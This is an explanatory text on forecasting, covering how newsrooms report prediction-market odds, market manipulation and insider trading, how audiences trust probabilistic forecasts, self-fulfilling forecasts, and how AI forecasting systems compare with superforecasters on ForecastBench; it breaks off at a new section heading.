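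A news story usually reports an event and quotes someone about it, but a forecast of 52% provides neither an event nor a quote. If the 52% is the median of forty answers, it may not even be any one forecaster's opinion. Prediction market prices partly solve this problem because they keep changing, so a reporter can write that a candidate's odds "jumped" overnight. A careful survey published once a year gives her much less to write about.

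Journalists also can't really find out why a market has settled on a particular number, CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) points out, though they can check how much money traders have bet and look for suspicious trades. A market gives a single figure, without the margin of error that usually comes with a poll. Astead Herndon of *Vox*, quoted by Calderone in *The Media Front*, complained that journalists now guess what will happen when they could be asking why. Forecasting groups that survey named people can do better at explaining their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel members, for example, write down their reasons, so a reporter can quote the most and least worried of them.

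A single outcome can't prove a 70% forecast wrong, but when the favourite loses, some people go further than calling forecasters slippery and claim the election was fraudulent. In June 2026, prediction-market traders favoured Spencer Pratt, a Republican, to get through the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and he lost. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* reported that right-wing influencers presented the odds as evidence of fraud. Some of their posts carried "paid partnership" labels. The prediction market Kalshi has since told the people it pays not to question official results.

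News reports often avoid the difficulty by counting hits and misses. WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026) repeated Polymarket's claim to have been 98.4% accurate in the midterms and Kalshi's claim of 96.6% for the House of Representatives. These figures count how often the favourite won, and most House seats are safe. If 400 of the 435 races were certain, a person who got those right and tossed a coin for the rest would be right about 96% of the time. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), made a better comparison, between the markets and forecasts based on polls and similar data. It found that the markets did no better for most of the campaign, but did better close to the vote, when the polls had become stale.

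### What newsrooms are telling their staff

The fullest guidance comes from Subramaniam Vincent, a media ethicist at Santa Clara University, who warns reporters in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* not to treat a market price as a kind of poll. A poll result of 60% means that six in ten respondents support a candidate, while a price of 60 cents means that traders think she will probably win. A trader who bets $10,000 also has far more influence on the price than one who bets $10. By that standard, CNN's spokesperson was mistaken to call prediction markets a "real-time measurement of public sentiment". CNN does have internal rules about which markets to cite, and says it uses market data only alongside other evidence.

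Market odds and polls may also not be independent evidence, because traders read the polls. The day before Michigan's Democratic Senate primary in August 2026, Enten told viewers that Kalshi gave Abdul El-Sayed a 98% chance of winning. LoGiurato (2026), in *Michigan’s Polling Mirage*, objected that the polling behind the odds was flimsy. A reporter who cites a poll and then a price that agrees with it may be counting the same evidence twice.

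Tofel, who has written ethics codes for newsrooms, is friendlier to the markets in *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets*. He thinks prices are useful for turning polls into a chance of winning and for following the vote count on election night. But he sees no reason to expect a crowd to have special insight into questions that nobody can answer yet. He would ban senior editors from betting on these markets at all, and reporters from betting on subjects they cover.

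Several newsrooms restrict betting by their staff. *Why We Changed Our Code of Ethics to Address Prediction Markets* explains that ProPublica staff may not bet on any news event, even one ProPublica would never cover, because readers might wonder what else they were betting on. NPR and the *New York Times* have similar rules. ProPublica staff may still bet on the Super Bowl if they aren't covering it.

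### Five objections to quoting a market

The most common complaint is that the price may come from very few trades. CNN presented Kalshi's 43% chance that Donald Trump would acquire part of Greenland as people "putting their money where their mouth is". Public Notice found that the price had risen from 30% to 39% between 3 and 5 January 2026 with just $24,000 of purchases, and had touched 60% at one point on 4 January. Trading volume varies widely between contracts. Traders bought $44 million of contracts on Florida's governor's race on Kalshi but only $141,000 on Polymarket, and one Florida House race attracted about $32,000 in bets. A reporter therefore has to look up the volume for the particular contract, because the size of the exchange doesn't show how much trading is behind a given price.

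Dow Jones and CNBC defend prediction-market prices as the wisdom of crowds. However, Vincent cites a study of 1.72 million accounts in which 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right level, while the others supplied much of the money. "The crowd" is therefore a misleading name for the source of the prices, though this doesn't make them inaccurate.

A second worry is manipulation. A rich supporter might buy a candidate's contracts to make her look like a winner. Kalshi replies that other traders cancel out such attempts by betting against them. Attempts on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, had no discernible effect, but Iowa limits each trader to $500, and larger exchanges have no such limit. If a contract is worth 30 cents and the supporter wants to hold its price at 40, he loses ten cents on average for each one he buys. His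 total cost depends on how many contracts other traders will sell him. It is $20,000 for 200,000 contracts, which is cheap publicity for a Senate campaign, but $2 million for 20 million.

Other traders can't counteract someone who controls the event they are betting on. The Justice Department investigated George Santos, a former congressman, over a market on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. WHRO's *Covering the wild world of prediction markets* (2026) reported in September that Kalshi had fined him more than $70,000 for insider trading and banned him for life.

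The best-documented case of alleged insider trading concerns Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier who took part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he turned bets of about $33,000 on Polymarket into more than $409,000. He has pleaded not guilty. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has suggested that insider trading can do some good by bringing information out sooner. It may make prices more accurate, but a reader can't tell whether a sudden rise reflects secret information or a rumour. Both exchanges announced bans on trading with confidential information in March 2026.

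Sometimes a newspaper has inside information that traders lack. Polymarket traders gave Eric Swalwell a 64% chance of becoming governor of California until the *San Francisco Chronicle* published an investigation into allegations of sexual misconduct. A *Chronicle* editor who checked the odds that week would have learned nothing about the race that her reporters didn't know better. Vincent also warns that sources can bet first and then give a reporter the story that will move the price.

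Exchanges often settle contracts based on press reports. Kalshi keeps its election markets open until four of eight chosen news organisations have called the race. This is a sensible way to avoid disputes, but reporters make mistakes. During the 2026 World Cup final, a Fox sportscaster mistook Matt Damon for Brad Pitt, and several news outlets repeated the error. According to WNYC's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy*, Kalshi followed its rules and paid people who had bet that Pitt would be there, even though he wasn't.

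Prediction markets can also put reporters in danger. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian of the *Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Traders bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and its rules excluded intercepted missiles. People who stood to lose money wanted Fabian to write that Israel had intercepted this one. He received death threats, someone forged emails in his name, and a journalist at another outlet was offered a share of the winnings to persuade him. Fabian didn't change his report. Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts it could identify. Over 90% of the trading on the contract took place after the missile had landed, so most of the money was bet on how a journalist would describe something that had already happened.

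The last objection is to publishers profiting from a source they cite. Tofel fears that a newsroom partnered with one exchange will miss stories on its rivals or go easy on insider trading. The New Republic's *The Media’s Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil’s Bargain* compares the deals with advertising, which newsrooms have long kept apart from reporting. It notes, however, that these deals can put the sponsor's product inside the news without a clear label. Darcy (2026), in *The Times’ Kalshi Gamble*, describes unease at the New York Times Company when its sports site, *The Athletic*, was in talks with Kalshi. An opinion piece in The Intercept (2026) argues that outlets should make no deal that lets them profit from the markets' success.

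Kalshi says that its partners decide what to report and that it never tells them which markets to cite. The *Wall Street Journal* offers some evidence that a newsroom can stay independent. Three days before the midterms, it published an article on how badly the markets had done in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, which Political Wire quoted under the same headline, *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). However, one critical article doesn't show what the paper might have left out.

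### What heavy trading can and can't do

A market is liquid if traders can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much. Liquidity makes manipulation expensive and protects readers against stale prices and the kind of jump that $24,000 caused in the Greenland market.

Trading in prediction markets does little to correct a mistake that most traders share. Traders gave Flávio Bolsonaro high odds in Brazil's presidential election, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won. Trading also can't reveal what only one or two people know. In 2005, markets gave a more than 50% chance that prosecutors would indict Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, but prosecutors never indicted him.

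Liquidity can make some problems worse. A soldier with secret information can bet more in a liquid market before his bets move the price enough to expose him. People also have more reason to threaten a reporter over a disputed contract worth $14 million than over one worth a few hundred dollars.

### When 6 cents means less than 6%

Prices of unlikely events need particular care because they can overstate the odds. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if a certain disaster happens within a year trades at 6 cents. Most reporters would call this a 6% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is only 3% can bet against the disaster by paying 94 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it doesn't happen. Suppose also that the exchange charges half a cent per contract and pays no interest, while a bank pays 4%. Her 94.5 cents would grow to 98.3 cents in the bank, but the bet would return only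 97 cents on average. She therefore leaves her money in the bank, and the price stays at 6 cents even though she thinks it should be 3.

She would gain from the bet only if she thought the chance was below about 1.7%. Someone betting on the disaster would pay 6.5 cents, including the fee, and would do better than the bank only if the chance were above 6.8%. So if the true chance is between 1.7% and 6.8%, well-informed traders have no reason to move the price. Most of that range is below 6%. The table shows how the lower limit changes.

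| Contract trading at 6 cents | A bet against the event pays only if its chance is below |
|---|---|
| One year to run, no interest on the stake | 1.7% |
| One year to run, 4% interest on the stake | 5.5% |
| One week to run, no interest on the stake | 5.4% |

The distortion is therefore serious mainly for distant events on exchanges that pay no interest. Low trading volume makes it worse. If the trader is sure that the chance is 1%, she expects to earn about 0.7 cents more per contract than she would in bank interest. If she can buy only 5,000 contracts at that price, she ties up $4,725 for a year to earn an extra $36, which is probably too little to justify an afternoon of research.

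Halving every small probability automatically would still be a mistake. Angie Nixon won Florida's Democratic Senate primary in August 2026 by more than ten points, after Kalshi's traders had given her a 5% chance. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a study of 645 primaries by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group. In the races the group considered competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than Kalshi's prices implied, or roughly 26 times in 100 where the prices implied 20. The group has a point of view, and it decided which races were competitive. But it used prices from the day before each vote, when tied-up money hardly matters, so its result is compatible with the arithmetic above, in which cheap contracts can be overpriced a year ahead.

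### What a careful report would include

A reader first needs to know the exact question and its deadline. "A 43% chance of acquiring part of Greenland" could refer to a purchase, a lease or a new military base, and to this year or the end of a presidential term. The reader also needs the date of the forecast, because forecasts can change quickly. The community prediction on Ukraine, for example, rose from 45% to 70% in two weeks.

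A news story that cites a survey should give the number of forecasters and how far apart their forecasts were. A story that cites a market should give the amount traded on that contract, and preferably how much of it was traded recently. If the price has just jumped, the reporter should find out how much money moved it before writing about the jump.

A forecaster's record should come from questions similar to the one being reported. Good Judgment's results in 16 Senate races are relevant to the next Senate race but are very little help in judging its epidemic forecasts. Comparing a forecaster's average error with a competitor's is more informative than giving the percentage of its favourites that won.

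Finally, readers should know who benefits. Tofel wants newsrooms to explain how they gain from a deal, for example whether they earn more when people bet more. Just mentioning a "commercial relationship" doesn't tell readers that. Readers should also know how a forecaster benefits if it sells forecasts or campaigns on the subject.

A reporter can fit all this into two or three sentences. For the invented ceasefire, with invented forecasters, the report could read: "On 3 March, 41 forecasters gave a median chance of 12% that fighting between the two groups would kill at least 100 people in any week before the end of the year. Half of them answered between 7% and 20%. The foreign ministry pays the forecasters, who were slightly more accurate than past frequencies alone on 60 earlier questions about armed conflict." The reporter would still have to phone one or two of the 41 to ask the reasons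 for their forecasts.

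## Do people trust a source that speaks in probabilities?

A reporter who writes that there is a 12% chance of fighting, and that half the forecasters answered between 7% and 20%, is being honest about how little anyone knows. Officials, scientists and journalists often worry that readers will mistake this honesty for incompetence. Experiments have found little evidence for this, provided the uncertainty is given as a number. A source probably risks losing more trust when something it called unlikely happens.

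### What a range costs

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty lowers trust, using statistics of the kind that appear in the news. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third group saw the estimate and read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows their average ratings, where higher means more trust.

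| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust with the range could have been due to chance. But when the researchers pooled four experiments with 4,249 people, they found that the range did lower trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations. That is enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 44th. The sentence lowered it by 0.55, enough to move the same person to about the 29th. The range made no measurable difference to trust in the source. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough that people don't take the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

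Even a very wide range barely reduced trust when readers saw the central estimate and both ends of the range. They trusted a report that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, about as much as the bare figure. They trusted the number somewhat less when the text left out the central estimate or gave the range as "±99,000". Adding the word "estimated" didn't affect trust, but it also didn't make readers think the number was more uncertain.

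The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article, chosen at random, and 1,531 answered questions about it. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. The respondents were volunteers who already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7, so a more suspicious audience might react differently. In an experiment on migration figures, however, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less overall but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

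*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. Such averages can hide disagreement. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in some earlier studies of health risks saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

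All of these numbers described the present. Readers rarely find out whether an unemployment figure was right, but they can check an election forecast against the result on a known date.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Experiments with sports fans come closer to forecasting. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested whether people dislike uncertainty itself or only advisers who seem unsure of themselves. Across 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, mainly basketball and baseball games. The researchers took the sports advice from betting markets, so it was always good, but they varied its wording.

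Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants thought less of an adviser who began "I am not sure, but I think" than of one who said that the Chicago Cubs would win. They did not think less of an adviser who gave the Cubs a 57% chance, and they rated this advice above the flat prediction. They did mark down the vaguer "probably".

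*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) reports another study, in which participants chose between an adviser who made definite predictions and one who gave approximate chances. More than four in five chose the one who gave chances, whichever adviser was listed first. The post's author, who makes population projections for local councils, was surprised. Planners usually ask for a single number, partly because they find it hard to explain uncertainty to elected politicians. So a planner might trust a range but not want to present one at a council meeting.

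Liking advice is also different from following it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether stating uncertainty changes how often people follow advice, in 12 studies with 17,615 people. Participants in most of the studies predicted, for example, how many points two American football teams would score in total. They then saw a statistical model's forecast and chose whether their own prediction or the model's would count towards a cash bonus. Some saw only the model's best guess of 45 points, while others also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In the sports studies, people who saw the range chose the model's forecast about three percentage points more often. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what worried officials expect.

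The researchers suspected that people might find ranges less appealing after seeing some results fall outside them. In three of the studies, they showed half the participants how the model or adviser had done in 15 recent games. The effect of the range did not depend on whether people had seen this record. That is encouraging for forecasting groups, although few voters see 15 of a forecaster's results together.

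People may accept probabilities and still prefer bold ones. Wake Forest University (2001) described experiments in which students compared fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. Two-thirds said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. In the 2018 studies, uncertain advice was also more popular when it came with a larger probability. An adviser competing for clients therefore has a reason to say 90% when she believes the chance is 75%.

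A public record of forecasts should reduce the temptation to sound overconfident. Gaertig and Simmons, summarising other researchers' work, write that people tend to prefer overconfident advisers to calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily find out who was right. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself seems very certain. It also reports that advisers can seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if they are less confident on average. Good forecasters vary their confidence anyway, because some questions are harder than others.

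Officials worry that a figure such as 70% will make a guess look like a measurement and encourage recklessness. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those who read assessments with numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. That overconfidence is a better reason to train analysts than to keep numbers out of their reports.

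### What one miss proves

Suppose a perfectly calibrated source gives an 85% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. About 15 will not happen, and most people would say the source was wrong about those. If all 100 had happened, the source would have been badly calibrated, because its probabilities would have been too low.

Suppose a rival gave 70% to one of the events that didn't happen. The rival gave the actual outcome a 30% chance and the source gave it 15%, so the miss favours the rival by 2 to 1, which is weak evidence. A reader who had thought the source three times as likely as the rival to have the better estimate should still prefer the source, by 3 to 2.

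Each time an event happens, the evidence favours the source, but only by 85 to 70, or about 1.2 to 1, so it takes nearly four hits to make up for one miss. The table shows what a reader with no earlier preference should conclude if the source always says 85% and the rival always says 70%.

| Results so far | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| One miss | The rival, by 2 to 1 |
| 17 hits and 3 misses | The source, by about 3 to 1 |
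| 85 hits and 15 misses | The source, by about 450 to 1 |

If 85% is the right probability each time, the evidence will reach 20 to 1 in the source's favour after about 49 questions on average. A newspaper reader is unlikely to keep count that long. She remembers the forecast she cared about, and nobody shows her the other 99. She may also have read 85% as "yes", so she feels misled when the event doesn't happen.

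Forecasters who expect this reaction can protect themselves by moving their numbers towards 50%, since nobody can call an even chance wrong. But this gives their audience a worse forecast. A forecaster who believes 85% and says 60% raises her expected Brier penalty from about 0.13 to 0.19.

### The election of 2016

Just before the 2016 American presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning, the *New York Times* gave her 85% and HuffPost gave her 98%. Donald Trump won, and people often say that the forecasters got it wrong, without distinguishing between the three forecasts.

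Trump's victory counted much more heavily against some of them than others. FiveThirtyEight had given him a 29% chance and the *Times* 15%, so the result favoured FiveThirtyEight over the *Times* by about 2 to 1, as in the example above. HuffPost had given him 2%, so the result favoured FiveThirtyEight over HuffPost by more than 14 to 1. One election can therefore be quite strong evidence against a very confident forecast, but it hardly distinguishes between two moderate ones.

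Much of the disagreement was about whether the polls in different states could all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose a candidate will lose the election only if she loses three particular states, and she has an 80% chance of winning each. If the results are independent, her chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so her chance of winning the election is 99.2%. If the three states always go the same way, it is only 80%. Readers who saw 71% and 98% could not easily tell that an assumption of this kind, rather than different polls, could explain most of the gap.

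The result didn't prove that FiveThirtyEight was right to say 71% either. Presidential elections happen every four years, so it would take almost two centuries to get the 49 questions in the earlier calculation. Judging an election forecaster sooner requires looking at other races too, preferably from several years.

Readers can also misunderstand what the percentage measures. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-person race, with a typical error of two points, her chance of winning is about 84%. Someone who mistakes the 84% for her share of the vote will expect a landslide. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that forecasts of the chance of winning confused many people and made them more certain of the result than forecasts of vote share did.

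*In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to keep readers' trust after such surprises. Participants saw simulated presidential forecasts on a realistic website, followed by results that were sometimes unexpected. Short written summaries and charts made of dots, each standing for an equally likely result, kept the most trust over time, though Democrats and Republicans reacted somewhat differently. Showing people afterwards where the result fell within the forecast made little or no difference on average. Forecasters may therefore do better to explain the uncertainty clearly beforehand than to defend the forecast after a miss.

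### What forecasters say happens to them

Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, interviewed 21 people from business, government, aid work and universities about the harm that forecasts can do. Most worked with statistical forecasts of sales, disease, migration and the like, and none of the listed jobs was at a forecasting platform or prediction market. The researchers sought out very experienced people and asked them directly about harm, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often.

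Several interviewees described getting the blame for ordinary error. One said that when a forecast is too low and the company loses sales, people blame the forecast and forget that some error was inevitable. Another imagined an employer asking, "We're paying you all this money. Why can't you give us a good forecast?" The interviewee thought a forecaster could lose her job for answering that the future is too uncertain, even if that were true. Lower stakes may explain why people in the experiments liked uncertain advice. A sports fan choosing between two strangers' tips has less to lose than a manager who has to explain a warehouse full of unsold goods.

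Fear of blame can also distort forecasts. One professor described a company where staff kept their sales forecasts low so that they would look good when sales turned out higher. The operations department believed the forecasts and couldn't cope with the number of new customers, who then had to wait to be connected. The staff would have had less reason to do this if they had been scored on accuracy, with equal penalties for forecasts that were too high and too low.

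A source that makes many forecasts will have many misses for critics to quote. An infectious disease researcher said that the wrong forecasts that piled up during the COVID-19 pandemic made it easy to claim that forecasts are useless. Even a well-calibrated platform that gives 2,000 events an 85% chance will have about 300 misses on its website. A commentator who says only that something "could well happen" will have none, although his record is worth much less.

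A researcher who forecasts influenza told Rostami-Tabar and colleagues that health staff had not allowed the forecasts to be published in real time, so they appeared only in academic papers after the season was over. Early in a flu season the range of possible outcomes is wide, and one interviewee said some officials thought that publishing it would look like admitting they didn't know what was going on. The experiments on unemployment figures suggest that these officials overestimate how much a range would damage trust, although a flu forecast, unlike those figures, can turn out wrong in public.

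Forecasters can face more serious consequences than a poor reputation. Italian courts convicted scientists after a deadly earthquake at L'Aquila, though judges overturned most of the convictions on appeal. One interviewee said that forecasters had gone to jail for failing to predict the earthquake, while another thought the issue was poor communication of the risk. The difference matters because scientists can't reliably predict earthquakes, but they can avoid carelessly reassuring the public. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues use the case as an example of "moral luck", in which people judge someone partly by events outside that person's control.

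Warnings that lead to action create another problem, because the public usually can't tell whether the action prevented the harm or the harm was never coming. A successful warning then looks like a false alarm. One interviewee, talking about lost trust, recalled that the American government had once vaccinated a large part of the population against an epidemic that never developed. (The interviewee placed this under George W. Bush, but it sounds more like the swine flu campaign of 1976, under Gerald Ford.) It isn't clear from the remark whether the vaccinations stopped the epidemic or there was never going to be one.

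Even an accurate forecaster can lose credibility by explaining a forecast badly. The infectious disease researcher complained of news reports during the pandemic that said scientists had predicted something terrible, "with no nuance". The interviewees suggested stating the assumptions and uncertainty clearly, and finding out afterwards how people used the forecast. One also suggested controlling who can see forecasts. That might prevent misuse, such as an army planning attacks using forecasts of where refugees will gather. But if a group hides its forecasts, outsiders can't check its record.

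### Forecasts that change what happens

Publishing a forecast can make the event less likely (a self-defeating forecast) or more likely (a self-fulfilling one). Either effect makes the source's record harder to interpret, because the record then partly reflects how the audience reacted.

Suppose an epidemic has a 60% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it vaccinates people, and the government will vaccinate only if the published forecast is above 30%. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the government vaccinates and the true chance falls to 10%. If she publishes 10%, the government does nothing and the true chance is 60%. No number she could publish would be correct. If she published 60% in ten such cases, about one epidemic would follow, and a reader checking her calibration would conclude that she was an alarmist.

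She can avoid this by publishing two conditional forecasts, 60% without vaccination and 10% with it, so readers can judge her by the one that applies. This works only if she can name the response in advance and say clearly afterwards whether it happened, which is easier with a vaccination campaign than with millions of people deciding to be more careful.

Self-fulfilling forecasts can do harm even when they are accurate. A government technology specialist told Rostami-Tabar and colleagues that a published forecast of protests might lead a government to crack down early and so provoke the unrest. A recession forecast can persuade households and firms to spend less, which helps cause the recession. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, calls it a critical risk that superforecasters' predictions could influence officials, markets or the public in this way, but does not test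 how often this happens. In AI policy, a forecast that superintelligence is close might persuade one government to slow its companies down and another to race ahead.

Election forecasts can also be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. One professor in the interview study gave the example of voters who stay at home because the polls indicate that one party will win, and noted that some countries have banned such polls. The forecast is self-defeating if the favourite's supporters stay at home, and self-fulfilling if the other side's supporters give up. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes ran experiments, including a game where voting had a cost, and concluded that forecasts of the chance of winning lower turnout. They thought the effect was probably greater for the candidate in the lead, and suggested that it may have hurt Clinton in 2016. A laboratory game can't show whether it lost her enough votes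 to matter.

A self-fulfilling forecast can also make its source look better than it deserves. Suppose a bank has a 4% chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast, but a published forecast scares away depositors and adds half the forecast figure to that chance. A forecast of 4% would then raise the true chance to 6%, and the only accurate forecast would be 8%. A forecaster who published 8% for many such banks would be perfectly calibrated, even though twice as many would fail as if she had published nothing.

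## What changes when AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters?

The forecasting groups described so far rely on people who read the news, argue with each other and settle on a number. An AI forecaster, a system built on a large language model, can do similar work in minutes. In 2026 the best of these systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on the kinds of question that forecasting platforms score.

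### From a question to a probability

In July 2026 Alexander asked a system from the start-up FutureSearch, which had given him access, how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The answer was 7%. The reasons given were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of vaccine research had failed, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

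AI forecasters usually run on the same kind of model as a chatbot. Developers add a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through research, forecasting and checking. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's studies of AI forecasters, found that a good scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Prize-winning systems in an autumn 2025 tournament called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others.

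Careful research can give a system an advantage. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, according to Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with the company. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of successful systems. One of these systems had counted 29 cities from the dots in an image of a website. But the builders often added complicated features that didn't help. Simple errors can also badly hurt a system's accuracy. Some systems have mistaken an open question for one already settled and given a nearly certain answer.

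Most developers combine several forecasts, often from different companies' models, and then correct the result. A common correction, Platt scaling, raises the odds to a power, as the Good Judgment Project's formula does, and then multiplies them by a constant. The developer estimates both from past forecasts. With a power of 1.5 and a constant of 1, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%.

Some developers also cap the forecasts. Suppose a system's forecast is 99.9% but its developer limits it to 97%. Under the logarithmic score, the cap worsens the score by 0.03 points when the event happens and improves it by 3.4 when it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 116 of these forecasts is wrong.

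### Parity on ForecastBench

The main evidence that AI has caught up comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. All its questions are about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of question. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program writes "dataset questions" from published figures, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

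In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat the best of 17 language models. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the test's data, Dominus (2026) reports that 39 superforecasters each forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. AI systems have since answered new questions every two weeks, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083, which was 0.017 better than the market's 0.100.

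The table compares this lead with that of the best AI system, from the start-up Cassi AI, as of August 2026.

| Forecaster | Lead over the market | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.035 |
| Cassi AI | 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.040 |

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters across both kinds of question. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value of 0.41 means a gap as large as the one observed would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. The institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

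### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells the human forecasts that these systems might replace, so it has an interest in finding fault with the test, while the AI start-ups have an interest in defending it. Still, Good Judgment's objections are specific enough to check.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems, which keep improving, are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters who made those forecasts worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas the firm's own forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time. About eight people answered each question, while even the firm's basic commissions typically use at least 16. This is a strong objection, because teamwork and updating both improved accuracy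 in the original Good Judgment Project. ForecastBench therefore shows that AI systems match the combined forecasts of hurried individuals, which is a lower standard than matching a superforecasting team.

The firm also objects that humans and machines answered different questions. The difficulty adjustment would be unfair if one side had more questions on which the market was easy to beat. Dominus found that forecasters gained more when the market was unsure, but correcting for this moved the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so the objection matters little for market questions. The check does not cover the dataset questions, which make up half of the overall score.

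Developers now know which data sources the dataset questions use, so they can prepare for them. Good Judgment calls this an open-book exam for AI that the humans took blind. It adds that some market questions also depend mostly on data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage in looking up figures. That advantage is a reason for an official to use AI to forecast a published statistic, but it is little evidence of how well AI would forecast a coup.

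Another objection is that AI systems may copy market prices. Forecasters in the test, including the superforecasters, saw each market's price from ten days before the deadline. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On the test's 100-point index, where answering 50% every time scores 50, Dominus estimates that copying the price shown would score 70.9. Copying the newer price from the day of the deadline would score 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, so copying alone can't explain Cassi's result.

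Seeing the market price may explain much of what weaker systems achieve. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None, including Cassi and the superforecasters, did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. In a survey quoted by Good Judgment, one respondent had warned that with enough attempts some AI system would pass the human score by chance.

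Good Judgment is partly right that the headlines overstated the evidence. In March 2026, commentators announced parity because four Google DeepMind models had passed the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking that included only dataset questions. By mid-April, only one of the four was still ahead. The firm also called the institute's July announcement on X "clickbait", but the accompanying article had "likely" in its title and listed the main caveats, including the age of the human forecasts.

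*Not So Fast* describes the firm's preferred evidence, a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system that relied heavily on the market did about as well as the market. The firm says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they held their probability of a cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. However, the Federal Reserve meets only eight times a year, and the test covered one AI system on one subject that the superforecasters know well.

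### When both sides answered the same questions

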